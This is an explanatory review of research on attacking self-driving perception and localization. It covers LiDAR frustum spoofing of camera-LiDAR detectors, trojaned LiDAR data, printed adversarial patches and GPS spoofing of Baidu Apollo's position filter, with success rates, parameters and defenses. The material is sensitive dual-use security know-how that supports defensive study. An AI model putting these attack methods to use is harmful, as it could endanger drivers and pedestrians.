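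Two of them, Frustum-PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet, first use an image detector to draw a 2D box around each object. They then select the LiDAR points that project into that box, and a second network locates the object among those points. False points outside every box never reach the second network. The third, AVOD, fuses camera and LiDAR features. It has no such explicit filter, so it must have learned to require support from the image.

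EPNET, which also fuses features, remained vulnerable. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its high rate of false detections. On clean KITTI data, nearly 40% of the objects it detected did not exist.

### The frustum attack

A camera image doesn't fix an object's distance, so the positions that project into one 2D box form a pyramid, called a frustum, that widens with distance from the camera. If a car is 25 m ahead and 2 m to the right, a false point 32 m ahead and 2.56 m to the right lands on the same pixel, because the projection formula f·X/Z gives the same result for both.

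The frustum attack places false points in front of or behind a real car, along the line of sight to it. The points seem consistent with the camera image because it shows a car in that direction. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is.

In one example, a real car 25 m away had 238 LiDAR points on it, and the simulation added 20 false ones in a random pattern 7 m behind it. Frustum-PointNet put its box around the false points instead of the car, even though the car had almost twelve times as many. Hallyburton and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

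Guesmi and Shafique (2024) write in *Navigating Threats* that the core assumption of fusion is that at least one sensor will usually provide reliable information. That assumption holds here because the camera works perfectly, but the camera doesn't measure the quantity that the attacker changes.

The attack can have three outcomes. The detector may report a nonexistent object at the false points, which could make the vehicle brake or swerve. It may miss the real car, which the vehicle could then hit. Or it may do both, so that the real car seems to have moved. Frustum-PointNet allows only one object per image box, so whenever it accepts the false points, it also misses the real car.

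The table shows how often the detectors reported an invented object.

| System | Type of fusion | False points placed without regard to the camera | False points in line with a real car 15–60 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, PointRCNN, PIXOR | none (LiDAR only) | high success rate | nearly 100% of cars |
| Frustum-PointNet | image boxes select LiDAR points | generally under 5% of attempts | nearly 100% of cars |
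| Frustum-ConvNet | image boxes select LiDAR points | generally under 5% of attempts | nearly 100% of cars, fewer at 40–60 m |
| AVOD | feature-level | generally under 5% of attempts | nearly 100% of cars |
| EPNET | feature-level | vulnerable | nearly 100% of cars |

The last two columns differ partly because they measure different things. The first gives the share of attempts that worked, and the second gives the share of real cars for which at least one of many combinations of point count and distance worked. Nearly every car was vulnerable to at least one combination, but that doesn't mean nearly every attempt worked. Attempts generally worked better when the real car was farther away, and they mostly failed when the false points were so close to the car that the detector merged the two.

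Hiding a car was harder. At 35 m, well-chosen false points could hide about half of the cars from every system except EPNET.

Random clusters of points worked about as well as car-shaped ones, and the attack needed fewer than 20 points on average for nearly all the detectors.

### Why CARLO, ShadowCatcher and LIFE missed the false points

Laser pulses can't pass through a car, so CARLO counts the LiDAR points beyond a detected object, in the same direction, and rejects the object if too many pulses seem to have gone through it. This works well against false points in an empty lane close to the vehicle. But when the false points are behind a real car, that car has already blocked the pulses, so few seem to pass through the invented object. Between 99.8% and 100% of successful frustum attacks on the fused detectors got past CARLO.

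CARLO also gives an attacker a new way to hide a car. False points behind a real car make it look as if pulses had passed through the car, so CARLO rejects it. At 50 m, this worked in more than 40% of cases.

A solid object should leave a "shadow" without LiDAR points behind it, so ShadowCatcher rejects any detected object whose shadow looks abnormal. However, a fake object placed behind a real car already sits in the car's shadow. Between 58% and 91% of the attacks on fused detectors succeeded despite this check, which also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. ShadowCatcher's designers had reported much better results, but Hallyburton and colleagues point out that the designers tuned it on the test data and gave it the true object boxes instead of a detector's output.

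LIFE checks the camera against the LiDAR in three ways. It matches the objects that each sensor detects in the front view, compares distinctive points in the images with LiDAR depth, and uses learned models to predict what each sensor should record. The first and third checks compare the sensors in the image plane, where the false points agree with the picture. The second measures depth with a stereo camera, but only at a sparse set of points, so it can miss the false cluster.

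Hallyburton and colleagues did not run LIFE against the frustum attack, so this argument is untested. It is still fairly strong, because LIFE's own designers had reported that the method fails when most of the fake points are behind or very near existing objects.

The tests of CARLO and ShadowCatcher used only false points placed 5 to 16 m behind a real car. If the points were in front of the car, the LiDAR pulses that reach the car would seem to pass through the fake object, which is what CARLO checks for. CARLO's near-total failure may therefore not extend to false points in front of a car.

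### Successive frames and Baidu Apollo

A self-driving car doesn't normally act on a single frame. A tracker links detections over time, predicts where each object should be next, and ignores detections too far from the prediction. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter with a common form of this test, which compares

g = zᵀQ⁻¹z

with a threshold, where z is the gap between the detection and the prediction and Q is the expected covariance of that gap. In one dimension, g is the squared gap divided by its variance. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m, a threshold at the 99% level accepts gaps of up to about 1.3 m. A car that suddenly jumps 7 m fails the test. One that drifts by 1 m per frame passes, and each accepted position shifts the next prediction.

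In the first of two case studies, a simulated attacker at an intersection inserted ten false clusters over two seconds, each closer to the vehicle than the last. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In the second case study, on a highway, five false detections over one second made a car traveling at the same speed as the vehicle appear to accelerate away. Adaptive cruise control would then speed the vehicle up toward that car, although the study did not run a cruise controller.

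At the intersection, the tracker's confidence became very high near the predicted impact, which was a clear integrity failure. On the highway, its confidence in the car's position fell, so a planner that took this into account would have had some warning.

For the Apollo test, Hallyburton and colleagues recorded a simulated drive, added false points in front of a real car, ran Apollo on the altered recording and replayed its driving commands in the simulator. Apollo, which uses late fusion, detected the false points as a nearby object and made an emergency stop in its lane. This is only one scenario. They also wanted to test false points behind the real car, but Apollo had almost no ability to take evasive action, even when a real car drove straight at it.

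### What the hardware tests showed

Most of these results come from software that added points to recorded or simulated data. The hardware test showed only that a laser could place a cluster of points in line with a real car and control how near or far the cluster appeared. The spoofer and the LiDAR were both stationary. No test combined a real laser, a moving victim and a fused detector controlling the vehicle.

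That test also used a single LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine LiDAR models and measured point injection on seven. They could inject more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, so the simulations' 200-point limit was modest for that sensor. But it was the only one of the seven in which they could inject points in a pattern they chose.

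Newer LiDARs prevent this mainly by varying the timing of their pulses. A LiDAR calculates distance as d = c·t/2, where t is the time until the echo arrives and c is the speed of light, so a timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 cm. To place a false point, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire. If the firing time varies unpredictably by 100 nanoseconds, the false points scatter over 15 m. Some LiDARs instead use fingerprinting, in which they send pulses in a pattern and check the echo for it.

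Newer LiDARs still accept false points. When Sato and colleagues fired unsynchronized pulses, five newer models registered between 28 and more than 19,000 false points, but the attacker could not choose their distances. The frustum attack tolerates random patterns, but its simulated clusters were at most a few meters across, so the lack of control over distance still matters.

Attackers can still inject some false points when a LiDAR's timing is only weakly randomized. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that attacks could succeed more than 35% of the time against industry-grade detectors despite randomized timing. Those detectors used LiDAR alone, so the figure isn't evidence that a frustum attack would get past a fused system with a newer sensor.

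Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, moved the hardware tests to a private road. Against an older LiDAR on a car traveling at 60 km/h, they injected about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 m from a false wall. In a separate test, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware at 15 km/h stopped for such a wall. The researchers agree that randomized timing effectively prevents this kind of injection.

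An attacker can remove real points by flooding the receiver with pulses, without controlling where the false points land. With a newer LiDAR that randomizes its timing, this attack made the detector miss a pedestrian at least 96% of the time at 60 km/h until the car was 20 m away. With another newer LiDAR that uses fingerprinting, the detector missed the pedestrian every time beyond 40 m. Between 20 and 30 m, it missed the pedestrian half the time, as it did without an attack.

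This explains an apparent disagreement between two papers. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes randomized LiDARs as an effective defense against injected points, which add false objects. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) is about losing real objects, and argues that neither randomization nor fingerprinting prevents serious consequences such as missed pedestrians. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a chip meant to address both problems by using only echoes of its own laser, with random parameters that change on every shot.

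The 2025 road tests do not show whether a camera would have saved the pedestrian, because the detectors Sato and colleagues attacked used only LiDAR. They still consider fusion far from sufficient as a defense. Flooding leaves a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, and they expect software could recognize this pattern and slow the car.

### LiDAR data altered inside the vehicle

Randomized pulses don't help if someone changes the data after the LiDAR has measured it. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who has compromised the LiDAR, for example through a malicious part or software update. The attacker can change the distances in the data packets but has no access to the camera or the driving software. Basic checks on packet timing and the number of points don't reveal the change.

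In a simulator, the attack made the camera-LiDAR version of Apollo brake for a fake object. When the attacker replayed earlier LiDAR frames in reverse order, Apollo crashed into a stopped car.

The study also tested two defenses. The first checks whether the two sensors agree that an object is real. A tracker usually keeps one score per object, the logarithm of the odds that it is real. The score rises when a sensor detects the object and falls by −log(1 − P) when a sensor that should detect it with probability P does not. Suppose the LiDAR adds 3 in every frame, while the camera, with P = 0.8, subtracts 1.6. After five frames the total is about 7, a 99.9% probability that the object is real, although the camera has never detected it. The monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor, here 15 and −8, and rejects the object if the two scores differ too much.

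A frustum attack can get around this, because the camera detects a car in the right direction and its score rises as well. The second defense therefore estimates distance from the image too. It tracks objects in 3D separately with each sensor and checks whether the tracks match.

The table gives results for 36 KITTI scenes. "Unsafe" means the attack made the system perceive a nonexistent danger. The last two columns show how many more real objects per frame the tracker missed under attack than without one.

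| Design | Unsafe scenes, invented object | Unsafe scenes, moved object | Extra objects missed, moved object | Extra objects missed, hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 97% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Camera-LiDAR fusion | 56% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Fusion with score monitor | 25% | 35% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Separate 3D tracks | 3% | 0% | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Ordinary fusion did much worse against fake objects in this study than in the earlier one, where most fused detectors rejected them in at least 95% of attempts. Its figures count scenes instead of attempts, and its attacker had more control over the data. The type of fusion probably matters too. This design combines the outputs of the camera and LiDAR detectors and can accept an object that only the LiDAR detected, whereas Frustum-PointNet can detect only objects that the image detector has already found.

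Separate 3D tracks nearly eliminated false alarms from invented and moved objects. They did less well against the reversed replay, which still produced unsafe scenes in 14% of the KITTI drives, despite the claim in the study's introduction of under 5% for all attacks. Smaller shifts may also go undetected because the image gives only a coarse distance estimate.

When the attacker erased a car from the LiDAR data, ordinary fusion usually kept tracking it through the camera. Both defenses lost this benefit because they treated the disagreement between the sensors as a sign of a fake object and deleted the real car. The safety score doesn't reflect this loss because it counts only false alarms, not real obstacles the system misses. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that neither defense can distinguish a fake object added to one sensor's data from a real object removed from the other's.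 They suggest checking the surrounding LiDAR data for signs that someone has moved an object.

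## Printed patterns that attack only the camera

Spoofing a LiDAR takes a laser and precise timing, but anyone with a printer can alter what a camera records. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimized to make a neural network misread an image. Cheng and colleagues used such patches to try to make real objects disappear from the output of six camera-LiDAR detectors and, for comparison, the camera-only detector BEVFormer. They left the LiDAR data unchanged.

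These detectors get most of their accuracy from LiDAR, so the camera seems an unpromising target. DeepInteraction's mAP on nuScenes is 0.699 with both sensors and 0.692 when trained on LiDAR alone. BEVFusion-PKU, the Peking University version of BEVFusion, scores 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with cameras alone. Random noise in the LiDAR data also hurt fused detectors much more than random noise in the images.

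### How a changed image alters the fused features

Cheng and colleagues explain the attack with a very small network. An image network outputs two features, a₁ and a₂, and a LiDAR network outputs three, b₁ to b₃. The fusion layer computes each fused feature as a weighted sum of all five:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

If a patch changes the camera feature a₁ by Δ, every fused feature i with a nonzero weight wᵢ₁ for a₁ changes by wᵢ₁Δ. Later layers receive only the fused features, so they have no clean LiDAR data to compare them with.

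A small camera weight limits the effect of random noise, but an attacker can design the pattern to make Δ large. Suppose the weight is 0.1. Noise that shifts a₁ by 0.5 changes the fused feature by 0.05, while a pattern that shifts a₁ by 20 changes it by 2. A sensor can therefore add little to a detector's accuracy and still give an attacker an effective way in. (Kim and Ghosh's linear model adds that accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal how much weight each sensor has.)

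Some designs depend even more on the camera. Frustum-PointNet, for example, gives its second network only the LiDAR points inside the image detector's boxes. If a patch keeps the detector from drawing a box around a real car, the second network never receives the LiDAR points on that car. Cheng and colleagues made this argument but did not attack such a design.

### Mapping the sensitive parts of an image

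Trying a patch at every position in an image would take too long. Cheng and colleagues instead let an optimizer alter the whole image at once, through a mask M with values between 0 and 1:

x′ = x(1 − M) + pM

Here x is the original image and p is the replacement pattern. Where M is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where M is 1 the pattern replaces it. The optimizer adjusts both p and M to minimize

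L = L_scores + λL_mask

The first term is the mean squared confidence score of the detected objects, and the second is the mean squared value of the mask. Every altered pixel adds to the second term, so the mask stays high only where altering the image lowers the scores enough to offset that increase. The finished mask therefore maps the image's sensitive areas.

Cheng and colleagues call a detector object-sensitive if the mask's average value on objects is more than three times its average elsewhere, and globally sensitive otherwise. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR, PointAugmenting and BEVFormer were object-sensitive. BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT were globally sensitive, so a change to an empty stretch of road could affect whether they detected a nearby pedestrian. Ordinary heatmaps, which show the pixels that support a detection, would highlight the pedestrian but would not show this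 effect.

Tests with small patches confirmed the maps. A patch on the road left DeepInteraction's detections intact but made BEVFusion-PKU miss nearby objects. A patch covering two pedestrians sharply lowered both detectors' scores for them. DeepInteraction's other detections were mostly unaffected, while BEVFusion-PKU also missed surrounding objects.

The likely cause is the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer, whose self-attention combines information from distant parts of an image. DeepInteraction, TransFusion, UVTR and BEVFormer use ResNet, a convolutional network that computes each value from a small neighborhood, usually 3 × 3. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. This is fairly good evidence because they kept the same fusion method. But they tested only one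 model and compared its sensitivity maps without repeating the attack.

### Patterns on the road and on a car

For the main road test, Cheng and colleagues used a nuScenes clip in which the recording car waits at a traffic light. They used the first 245 frames to design a pattern for the road ahead and the other 245 to test it. In a second clip, they digitally placed a pattern over about a ninth of the rear of a car driving ahead and measured the detector's confidence score for that car.

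| Detector | Sensitive area | mAP, clean | mAP, pattern on road | Car's score, clean | Car's score, pattern on car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | whole scene | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | whole scene | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | objects | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | objects | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | objects | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
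| PointAugmenting | objects | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | objects | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road pattern worked only on the two globally sensitive models. The paper's introduction gives the fall from 0.824 to 0.353 as the result for both, but it is BEVFusion-PKU's alone, and BEVFusion-MIT lost considerably less. Pedestrians were among the worst affected. BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for them fell from 0.990 to 0.242. (The clean scores are higher than these detectors' usual scores because they come from a single clip.)

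The pattern on the car worked on every model. The six fused detectors' average score for the car fell from 0.728 to 0.156, and each detector's average ended below 0.3, the threshold Cheng and colleagues use for a valid detection. Accuracy on the other objects in the scene didn't change. A planner would therefore receive a normal-looking list of objects with one car missing, which is an integrity failure.

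These numbers come from one intersection and one target car, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. A further test of BEVFusion-PKU used a larger road pattern at various distances. The average precision for vehicles fell by 84% with the pattern 8 m away, but by only 3% at 8.5 m. A change that large over half a metre suggests that a few objects decided the result.

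### Tests in simulation and with a printed pattern

Cheng and colleagues also put a road pattern into the driving simulator CARLA. BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184, although they had designed the pattern using different pedestrians. Across four simulated times of day, the loss ranged from 53% to 66%.

For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern, laid it on a closed road and used a phone to photograph three volunteers standing near it, roughly where pedestrians had stood in a nuScenes scene. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs and left the LiDAR data and the other camera images unchanged. BEVFusion-PKU's average score for the three people fell from 0.672 without the pattern, almost the same as for the original pedestrians, to 0.217 with it.

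This shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed. The LiDAR data came from another place and time, so this was not a test on a working vehicle. But a flat sheet would hardly change the shape of a LiDAR scan, so using LiDAR data from the same scene would probably not have changed the result much.

Distance limits the attack more. In the test with the larger road pattern, BEVFusion-PKU lost 59% to 71% of its mAP when the pattern was 7 to 9 m away, but only 0.3% at 10 m. A moving car would normally have detected a pedestrian well before coming that close, but a car waiting at an intersection is more exposed. Patterns on vehicles can work from farther away if they are large enough. In a simulation with a car 15 m away, one such pattern lowered DeepInteraction's score for the car from 0.655 to 0.146, while one a quarter of the size lowered it only to 0.626.

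Cheng and colleagues expect object tracking to fail too, because the pattern affects every frame, but they did not test a tracker.

### Is a fused detector as weak as its most vulnerable sensor?

Cheng and colleagues argue that "the weakest link of fusion models depends on their most vulnerable modality". The results with the pattern on the car mostly support this. The pattern cut the fused detectors' scores by 69% to 89%, and the camera-only BEVFormer's by 90%, so intact LiDAR data helped only a little. A LiDAR-only detector would not have been affected, because the pattern never enters its input, so adding a camera made the detectors more vulnerable to this attack.

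Printed patterns aren't a good reason to remove the cameras, because detectors that use only LiDAR are much easier to deceive with false LiDAR points placed without regard to the camera. Removing the cameras would also lower the scores of five of the six detectors on clean data by between 0.007 and 0.088 mAP, though the loss is small in some cases.

The road pattern fits the claim less well. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, was almost unaffected, while BEVFusion-PKU, which also uses LiDAR, ended up with a lower mAP (0.353 against 0.514). Both received camera images containing a road pattern but processed them with different networks, so the vulnerability depends on the image network as well as the sensor.

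In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) digitally inserted traffic cones into nuScenes recordings and altered the cones' color and shape to make detectors miss them. To compare the two sensors directly, they also put the altered cone in one sensor's data and the normal cone in the other's.

| Detector | Normal cone | Altered in camera images only | Altered in LiDAR data only |
|---|---|---|---|
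| DeepInteraction | 0.543 | 0.049 | 0.366 |
| BEVFusion | 0.443 | 0.372 | 0.241 |

The scores are the detectors' average confidence that a cone is there. DeepInteraction was far more vulnerable through the camera, even though the camera adds almost nothing to its accuracy on clean data.

BEVFusion was more vulnerable to attacks on its LiDAR input, and it kept 84% of its score when only the images were altered. The most vulnerable sensor can therefore differ between detectors that use the same sensors.

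BEVFusion resisted this attack much better than BEVFusion-MIT resisted the pattern on the car. This may be because Cui and colleagues limited how far the colors could change and needed their cone to work in many scenes, while the pattern on the car could take any color and only had to work in one clip.

In detectors that combine cameras with radar, the camera is both the main source of information and the weak point. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* reports tests that degraded the data from one sensor at a time. Heavy blur in the camera images lowered the mAP of CRN, one of the detectors, from 0.473 to 0.353. In a separate test, removing 70% of the radar points lowered it only from 0.575 to 0.559. The paper attributes the difference to the way such detectors usually find candidate objects in the image first and keep only the radar returns that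 match them. The comparison is rough because blur and missing radar points can't be measured on a common scale.

Late fusion doesn't necessarily prevent these attacks. The driving systems Apollo and Autoware use it, and Cheng and colleagues expect a pattern to affect only the camera's detections in such systems, so the outcome depends on how much weight those detections get. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports that a weighted sum of radar and camera estimates did not prevent collisions. For example, if the radar correctly measures 30 m to the car ahead, the attacked camera estimates 70 m, and the camera gets 60% of the weight, the fused distance is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 54 m.

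### What the attacker must know, and which defenses help

The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Cheng and colleagues suggest an attacker could get the model through reverse engineering, a leak or open-source software. They also assume the attacker can record the target car or intersection beforehand. Their results don't show how well a pattern designed for one detector would work on another.

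*Agent-OBJ* (2026) presents a black-box attack that designs deceptive objects using only detectors' confidence scores, and reports that these objects also work on other perception systems. The objects are 3D, however, so this doesn't show that a flat pattern seen only by the camera would transfer as well.

Simple image filters did little to stop the attack. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Cheng and colleagues tested five filters, including JPEG compression, blurring and added noise, on DeepInteraction. When a filter left normal detection largely intact, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Such filters mainly disrupt faint changes spread over an image, but a printed pattern is large and bold.

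Cheng and colleagues recommend ResNet as the image network because it resists patterns on the road, but it doesn't protect an object that carries a pattern itself. TransFusion, which uses ResNet, had the largest loss of any fused detector in that test, at 89%.

### Effects on driving

A missed object matters only if it changes what the car does. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested how camera attacks affect driving in Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end models that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. The attacks, run in the CARLA simulator, altered only the camera images. These black-box attacks used blur, electromagnetic interference and faint changes that make detectors report nonexistent objects, not printed patterns. Driving scores fell by up to 99%.

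That figure doesn't necessarily mean the car crashed. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits two other vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36, while one that stops safely after 1% of the route scores 1. The test also covered only one route, 1,130 m long.

Sahu and colleagues propose a detector that looks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames, so that the car can stop safely. The detector might miss a printed pattern, because the pattern is a real object and looks consistent across cameras and frames.

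*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested patches digitally placed on other vehicles in recorded scenes. The attack was white-box and targeted four planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the best. It raised the collision rate of one planner, DiffusionDrive, from 1.3% to 13.6%, while a patch of random colors raised it to 2.2%. The other three planners' collision rates rose by between 1 and 7 percentage points. The paper describes the planners as working from camera images, so the experiment doesn't show whether LiDAR would have prevented the collisions. None of the planners checks its chosen path against the geometry of the scene before the car follows it, and the paper suggests adding such a check.

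## False GPS signals against Baidu Apollo's position estimate

A self-driving car keeps to its lane by comparing its position with a detailed map, so it has to know that position to within centimeters. Baidu Apollo calculates this position with a filter that combines GPS, motion sensors and a LiDAR locator, software that matches the current point cloud to one stored with the map. On Baidu's test drives, the estimate was accurate to about 5 cm.

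Civilian GPS signals aren't authenticated, so a transmitter near the car can drown out the satellites and make the receiver compute a position the attacker chooses. Many researchers expected fusion to defeat such spoofing, because the position estimate doesn't depend on GPS alone. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested that expectation on Apollo's filter in *Drift with Devil*.

A wrong position is dangerous even if the car detects every obstacle, because Apollo's perception software only looks for obstacles and the car relies on its estimated position to stay on the road.

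### How the filter weighs measurements and rejects outliers

A Kalman filter stores an estimate of the car's position, velocity and orientation, and variances that measure the estimate's uncertainty. It repeats two steps, which are easiest to follow for a single quantity, such as the car's left-right position.

In the prediction step, the filter moves its last estimate x̂ by the motion u that the motion sensors measured. It also adds a variance Q to its last variance P̂, because the motion measurement is imperfect:

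x = x̂ + u

P = P̂ + Q

In the update step, GPS or the LiDAR locator supplies a measured position z with a stated variance R:

K = P / (P + R)

x̂ = x + K(z − x)

P̂ = (1 − K)P

K is the gain, the fraction of the gap between prediction and measurement that the filter adds to the prediction. This is inverse-variance weighting of two readings, the prediction and the measurement. In Apollo, the motion sensors update 200 times a second, the LiDAR locator five times and GPS once.

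The filter first checks whether the measurement is plausible. It uses a chi-squared test, as did the tracker that Hallyburton and colleagues attacked:

(z − x)² / (P + R) ≤ 3.841

With this threshold, the filter accepts gaps of up to 1.96 standard deviations and rejects about one in twenty good measurements. When a measurement fails the test, the filter discards it or uses only part of it.

Suppose the reported GPS variance is 0.09 m², a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the filter's own variance is 0.01 m², the largest GPS error it accepts is 1.96 × √0.10 = 0.62 m. The gain is 0.1, so that error moves the estimate by 0.06 m. If the filter's variance is 0.09 m², the largest accepted error is 1.96 × √0.18 = 0.83 m, the gain is 0.5, and the estimate moves by 0.42 m. The second error is only a third larger than the first, but it moves the estimate almost seven times as far.

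The filter becomes more confident after every measurement it accepts, even a wrong one, because the variance formula again ignores the readings.

### The take-over effect

Shen and colleagues tested how far false GPS signals could push Apollo's position estimate, using a four-minute drive that Apollo's developers had recorded in Sunnyvale, California. They divided the drive into ten-second attack windows, each with ten GPS readings. At each reading, they tried sideways errors of up to 10 m in steps of 4 cm and kept the error that moved the estimate most.

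In 76% of the windows, even this could not move the estimate by 0.895 m, the distance at which a car in the middle of its lane would leave a local road. The first false reading moved it by 6 cm at most, and the LiDAR locator then supplied five correct positions before the next GPS reading. Fusion did protect the car most of the time. (The search picked the best error one reading at a time, so an attacker who planned several readings ahead might do better.)

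In 14% of the windows, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 m. It drifted so far from the car's true position that the filter began to reject the correct LiDAR positions as outliers.

This can happen because the filter compares each measurement with its own estimate, not with the other sensors' measurements. If the filter's variance and the LiDAR's are both 0.09 m², the filter rejects any LiDAR position more than 0.83 m from the estimate, even when it is the estimate that has drifted. After that, only GPS, which the attacker controls, can correct the position. Each false reading that passes the test shifts the estimate, so the next one can be farther from the true position.

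Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. In every window with a deviation above 2 m, the error grew exponentially, much as it did when they removed the LiDAR positions from the filter. Apollo's filter estimates velocity as well as position, and false positions probably distort the velocity estimate too, which would carry the position estimate farther between readings. A filter that tracked only position would drift more steadily.

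The take-over effect is an integrity failure that makes the car steer to correct an error that doesn't exist. If the position estimate drifts a meter to the right, the car moves a meter to the left to return to what it calculates is the center of the lane.

### Uncertainty in the filter and in the LiDAR position

Shen and colleagues traced the take-over effect by following the error through one false GPS reading, one LiDAR position and a second false GPS reading. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the two GPS errors, and Δ the distance by which the filter and the LiDAR would have disagreed without an attack. Leaving out the car's motion between readings, the error after each measurement is:

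d₁ = K₁δ₁

d_L = d₁ − K_L(d₁ + Δ)

d₂ = d_L + K₂(δ₂ − d_L)

If the filter is uncertain at the start, K₁ is large and the first false reading shifts the position estimate more. The LiDAR corrects less of this error if its position has a large stated variance, which makes K_L small.

The earlier example shows how the two combine. The table starts from the largest GPS error that the filter accepts, then applies five correct LiDAR positions. It assumes that Δ is zero and leaves out the uncertainty that the prediction step adds.

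| Filter's variance before the false reading | Error after the false reading | Error left if the LiDAR's variance is 0.01 m² | Error left if the LiDAR's variance is 0.25 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m² | 0.06 m | 0.01 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.09 m² | 0.42 m | 0.02 m | 0.22 m |

A false GPS reading hardly shifts the position estimate if the filter's uncertainty is low. If the uncertainty is high, the estimate shifts more, but a precise LiDAR measurement corrects almost all of the error. A substantial error remains only when both the filter's estimate and the LiDAR measurement are uncertain, and the next false reading then adds to it.

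The recorded drive showed the same two causes. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's initial uncertainty was large, and about 12 times as high when the LiDAR's uncertainty was large. The correlations were moderate (0.42 and 0.44), so these two factors only partly predict when a take-over will happen. Neither Δ nor the motion readings were strongly linked to take-overs. These results come from a single four-minute drive.

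Shen and colleagues also generated a drive without sensor noise, in which even the most effective false readings moved the estimate by no more than 0.076 m. The dangerous moments come from ordinary noise and imperfect matching to the map, which an attacker can neither control nor observe directly. When the filter's own estimate and the LiDAR position are both uncertain, the filter relies more on GPS. This is reasonable when all the data are genuine, but the spoofed signal in these tests also reported the normal GPS precision.

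### Success rates on six recorded drives

The attacker can't tell in advance when the filter will be uncertain, so Shen and colleagues designed an attack, FusionRipper, that waits for signs of uncertainty. The attacker follows the target in another vehicle and first applies a constant false offset to the target's GPS position. If the target begins to drift noticeably in its lane, the filter is probably uncertain, so the attacker quickly increases the offset.

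The tests used six drives, one from Apollo and five from KAIST, a South Korean university. When the attack could last two minutes and used the best settings for each drive, at least 97% of attempts produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% produced one large enough to put it in the oncoming lane. (The paper's detailed results give 91.1% for the oncoming lane.) Successful attacks took less than 30 seconds on average.

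The best settings differed for each of the six drives, and an attacker would not know them beforehand. Shen and colleagues therefore also chose settings using four of the KAIST drives and tried them on the fifth, which gave lower but more realistic rates.

| Test | Leaves the road | Enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each drive, average of six | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Settings chosen on other drives, average of five | 84.2% | 80.7% |
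| Apollo drive, best settings, with three times the expected spoofing error | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Apollo drive, constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Apollo drive, random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The KAIST recordings lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR locator needs, so the researchers replaced the locator's output with the car's true position and a typical reported variance. This made the attack harder than it would be in reality. The filter's estimate still diverged from the true position on those drives, so a take-over doesn't require the LiDAR to be wrong. The researchers also picked the three city drives on which the filter was most confident.

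In other respects the tests favored the attacker. The study altered recorded GPS data rather than broadcasting false signals to a moving car, and it assumed that the attacker could measure the target's position to within a few centimeters while following it. But the rest of Apollo didn't catch the error when all its modules, including obstacle detection, ran in a simulator. The car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another.

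Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one available to test. Shen and colleagues also attacked two general robotics filters, with success rates of 100%, but those filters had errors of more than a meter in normal operation, and random offsets usually defeated them too. It is unknown whether other companies' filters are vulnerable. Synced (2021) reported that the researchers had informed 29 companies developing or testing self-driving cars, and that 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix.

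### Speed and acceleration

In *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also studied Apollo's filter, which they say was used from version 2.0 of the software to version 10.0. Shen and colleagues had found no significant link between the motion readings and take-overs in their 2020 study, but Zhang and colleagues found that speeding up and driving fast both make the filter easier to mislead.

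The researchers built a filter of the same general type and fed it noise-free data, so that only the car's motion changed. The gain for GPS positions increased with acceleration. A constant GPS error moved the estimate up to 31% farther than expected when the car was turning and traveling faster. Turning at a steady speed made little difference. When they removed GPS velocity from the filter, the effect no longer varied with acceleration, which suggests that it depends on how the filter uses velocity.

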